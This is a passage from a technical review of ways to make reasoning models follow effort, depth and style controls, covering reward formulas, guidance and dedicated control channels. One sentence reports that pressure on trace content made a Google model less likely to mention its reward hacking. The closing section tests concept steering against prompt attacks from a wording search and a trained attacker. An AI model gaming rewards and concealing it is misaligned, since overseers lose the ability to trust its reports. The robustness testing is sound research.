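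where r is the requested effort as a fraction. If the correct traces average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 10,000 tokens at 100% effort and 2,000 at 20%. A fixed number of tokens would require the user to guess how much reasoning a problem needs, whereas this limit adjusts to the problem.

Kleinman and colleagues chose the effort level for each question at random, so the model could not infer it from the question. The average length is calculated from attempts at the same effort level, so the limit at 20% effort is always half the model's current average at that level, and training keeps pushing for shorter traces.

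Before this training, the models wrote traces of similar length at every effort level. After it, length and accuracy generally rose with the requested effort. On one easy problem, a model used 224 tokens at 50% effort and 1,183 at 100%, and answered correctly both times. The models matched their original accuracy with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. The requested effort also affected length on law-school admission and general-knowledge questions, although the training covered only mathematics.

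This doesn't prove that imitation would have failed, because the starting models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces without effort labels, which didn't teach them to respond to the effort sentence. The reward also sets only an upper limit on trace length. A short correct trace earns the full reward even at 100% effort, so longer traces increase the reward only if they lead to more correct answers.

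Kleinman and colleagues then used 45 problems to work out which effort setting would produce a requested share of the maximum length. On new problems, the average error was 11%. Their error formula doesn't take absolute values, so traces that are too long can cancel out ones that are too short, and the error on a single problem could be much larger.

The form of the reward matters too. In another experiment, the prompt told the model that a correct answer was worth p points, from 1 to 5, and the reward was

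$$R=\text{correct}-\frac{\lambda}{p}\times\text{length}$$

with "correct" equal to 1 or 0. With λ = 0.0001, the traces got shorter but didn't respond to p. With λ = 0.001, they did respond, but averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test.

A likely reason is that the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If every attempt is correct, only the length penalty varies, and rescaling cancels out λ/p. A question worth one point then gives the same training signal as one worth five. Rescaling can't cancel a change to r in the original reward, because that changes which traces get any reward.

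The drawback is the large number of attempts. Training took 1,000 steps with batches of 320, or about 5 million traces if each batch contained 320 questions.

### What reinforcement learning added to AdaCtrl

In AdaCtrl, the model chooses its own "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" tag during reinforcement learning, and the total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+0.5\,r_{\text{tag}}+0.5\,r_{\text{length}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is 1 if the tag matches the problem's difficulty, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if there is no tag. A problem counts as easy if more than 62.5% of the model's attempts succeed. The third term is always 0 after "[Hard]", but after "[Easy]" it depends on the trace's length l and the longest length L in the group:

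$$r_{\text{length}}=1-\frac{1-\cos(\pi l/L)}{2}$$

A trace a quarter as long as the longest gets a reward of 0.85, and a trace half as long as the longest gets 0.5. These rewards don't depend on a user's request, but a user can later force either tag.

These are Huang and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Forced "[Easy]" | Model chooses | Forced "[Hard]" |
|---|---|---|---|
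| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 314 tokens, 90.8% correct | 349, 91.0% | 2,058, 92.6% |
| MATH500 | 653, 70.8% | 3,196, 74.0% | 5,960, 71.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,652, 14.6% | 16,890, 21.3% | 17,563, 21.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 896, 10.0% | 15,749, 19.2% | 16,115, 22.1% |

The tag had a far larger effect than a plain request. Asking another 7-billion-parameter model to stay under 500 tokens shortened its answers by only 5–12%.

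More reasoning didn't always help. On MATH500 problems that the model would have tagged as easy, forcing the "[Hard]" tag corrected 27 wrong answers but made 47 right answers wrong. In 32 of those 47, the model found the right answer before switching to a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning improved the model's choice of tags. The model tagged 18% of AIME 2024 problems as hard before this stage and 99% after it. Its average response on that test grew from 5,553 tokens to 16,890.

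Imitation may already have taught the model to follow the tags, though. Huang and colleagues also trained a model only on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and it averaged 20,767 tokens on AIME 2024. The original Qwen model, which wrote the short training answers, averaged 1,806. If the imitation-only model wrote like the first after "[Hard]" and like the second after "[Easy]", its average would be

$$0.183\times 20{,}767+0.817\times 1{,}806\approx 5{,}280$$

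This prediction is close to the actual average of 5,553 tokens. The same calculation for AIME 2025 predicts about 5,850 tokens, and the actual average was 6,237. But the model generated these tags itself, and it might follow a tag less closely when the tag doesn't suit the problem. Huang and colleagues report results with forced tags only for the fully trained model.

Rewarding obedience to search_depth would be harder than rewarding obedience to a length field, because a program can count tokens but an annotator would have to rate the depth of every attempt, perhaps millions of them. The student could also learn to write whatever the annotator mistakes for depth. Such a reward would also put pressure on the content of the trace, and that kind of pressure made a Google model less likely to mention its reward hacking.

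### Leaving out the control string

A developer can delete the control string from a random share of the training examples. When a user omits the string, a student trained this way uses the mix of styles that usually goes with the question. The deletion takes almost no extra work and might have prevented Control-R-32B's collapse when it is given no fields.

Hiding the condition in some training examples is common in image generation. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes training a single network both with labels and with an empty token in their place. *GATS* (2024) trained agents to follow text instructions and hid the instruction in 2% of the training examples.

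Developers can also add examples of the default they want, instead of inheriting a mixture. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 361,018 replies written around a requested concept, and added 137,001 ordinary replies with no concept in the prompt. None of these three projects tested the approach on reasoning traces, and setting a default doesn't by itself make a model obey the field more closely.

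### Amplifying the control string

A model that can write with and without the string also allows guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the two. For each possible next token w, given the question and text so far, h, and the control string, C, the program computes

$$\hat P(w \mid h,C)\propto P(w \mid h)\left(\frac{P(w \mid h,C)}{P(w \mid h)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. At γ = 0 the string has no effect, at γ = 1 the model behaves normally, and above 1 the string's effect grows.

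Suppose the user requests a short solution to the odd-number problem, and the model's first token can only be "There", which begins the short solution, or "Okay", which begins a long one.

| First token | Without the string | With the string | Calculation at γ = 2 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" | 20% | 60% | 0.2 × 3² = 1.8 | 90% |
| "Okay" | 80% | 40% | 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 | 10% |

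Guidance can only amplify an effect that already exists. If the model ignores a field, the two predictions are the same and the ratio is 1. If the field also changes something the user didn't ask for, guidance amplifies that as well.

Guidance may need to be very strong when an instruction has a weak effect. In Van Deventer and colleagues' tests, instructions about reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's probability of starting with "Okay" from 99.89% to 99.40%. If all other openings are treated as one token, guidance with γ = 2 would raise their combined probability from 0.6% to only about 3%, and γ = 5 would raise it to about 84%. Many of those openings would still break the instruction.

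Strong guidance can also promote odd tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001% without the string and 0.1% with it gets 100 times as much weight at γ = 2 as at γ = 1. To prevent this, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) excludes tokens whose probability under the normal prompt is too low.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied guidance to language models without special training, since such models can usually continue a text whose beginning is missing. One chatbot did not follow an instruction to answer enthusiastically until they set the guidance strength, γ, to 5. Its answer then began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" Guidance nearly doubles the computation, which is a considerable increase for traces of 10,000 tokens or more.

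Another experiment applied guidance to step-by-step arithmetic reasoning. Mild guidance improved accuracy and produced more answers in a valid format. Strong guidance kept the format valid but made the reasoning worse. This experiment amplified the whole prompt instead of a control field, and it didn't measure whether the reasoning changed in a requested way.

Sanchez and colleagues' method can also use a second prompt instead of omitting the prompt. For Control-R, a program could compare "search_depth: 2" with "search_depth: 8" and keep the other ten fields the same. This would amplify only the effect of depth, and the model wouldn't have to work without a control string.

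### Separate parameters for each mode

Think and no-think modes may interfere with each other because they use the same parameters. *Path-Lock Expert* gives each layer two copies of its feed-forward part, one for each mode. These parts hold most of the model's parameters. The last think or no-think tag in the prompt selects the copy used for the whole response. During fine-tuning, each example updates only its own mode's copy and the parts that both modes share.

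The main comparison used 27,000 full traces and 27,000 direct answers to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are the no-think results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary architecture | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Separate feed-forward parts | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

Both had about the same accuracy in think mode, 60–61%. This is direct evidence about reasoning, but 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer. Some of the remaining reasoning behavior may come from the shared attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

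The results were less clear with Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, separate parts reduced reflection words from 3.22 per answer to none, but the average no-think answer grew from 2,910 to 3,857 tokens, so the reflection-word count alone overstates the improvement.

The model needs about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original, although the computation per token stays the same. A separate copy of these layers for each of the ten values of search_depth would require about seven times as many parameters as the original. The copies also wouldn't share what they learned, so the copy for a rare value would have to learn from very few examples.

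### A separate channel from the start

Castillo and colleagues built a separate control channel into a 3-billion-parameter model before pretraining. To get labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activations into features, many with recognizable meanings. They kept 16,261 of its 65,536 features and grouped the most useful into 844 units. For each segment of text, an encoder receives a list of some units present in the segment and usually some absent from it. Every layer of the main model has access to the encoder's output.

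At test time, the model predicts the units for its next segment and the user adjusts that prediction. In chat, this renews the control signal every few sentences, whereas a control string appears only once, before the trace. Renewing the signal could help keep long traces in the requested style.

Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Pythia-2.8B, a conventional model, on the same concept-based replies. The prompt-based version received an ordinary instruction about the concept, while the SteerLM-style version received up to four attributes with levels from 0 to 10, much like a control string. A judge model rated how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers then added text to the prompt to try to suppress the concept without spoiling the reply. They used a language model to search for effective wording in one attack and trained an attacker with reinforcement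 learning for the other.

| Method | Concept score before attack | Score kept after the wording search | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 1.61 | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Separate channel, set from example texts | 1.31 | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Separate channel, set from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| SteerLM-style fine-tuning | 1.13 | 73% | 11 of 33 |

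The prompt-based version steered the most strongly but held up less well against conflicting text. It probably still scored higher after the wording search, at about 1.4 compared with 1.2 for the best separate-channel version. In a harsher test, which optimized the added input directly as numbers instead of words, the prompt-based version ended at 0.56, while the separate channel kept 81% of its score and ended at 1.06.

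The comparison favors the prompt-based version in one respect, because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. The SteerLM-style version is a fairer match for the separate channel when the channel is set from a description, since both then work from one sentence about the concept. These two scored almost the same without an attack, so the channel's advantage was its resistance to conflicting text.

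Pythia also had different pretraining, which could explain part of the gap. A smaller experiment compared a 412-million-parameter model with a separate channel to a conventional model of similar size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks, the model with the separate channel scored 1.25–1.50 and the conventional model at most 0.83.

The requested concepts were mostly topics, such as electrical connections, and the model had no reasoning training, so it is unknown whether a separate channel could control search depth. This method also takes the most computation to adopt, because it can't simply be added to a finished model. Labeling took 5–10% of the computing budget, even with a small dataset reused nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labeling enough text to pretrain in a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.
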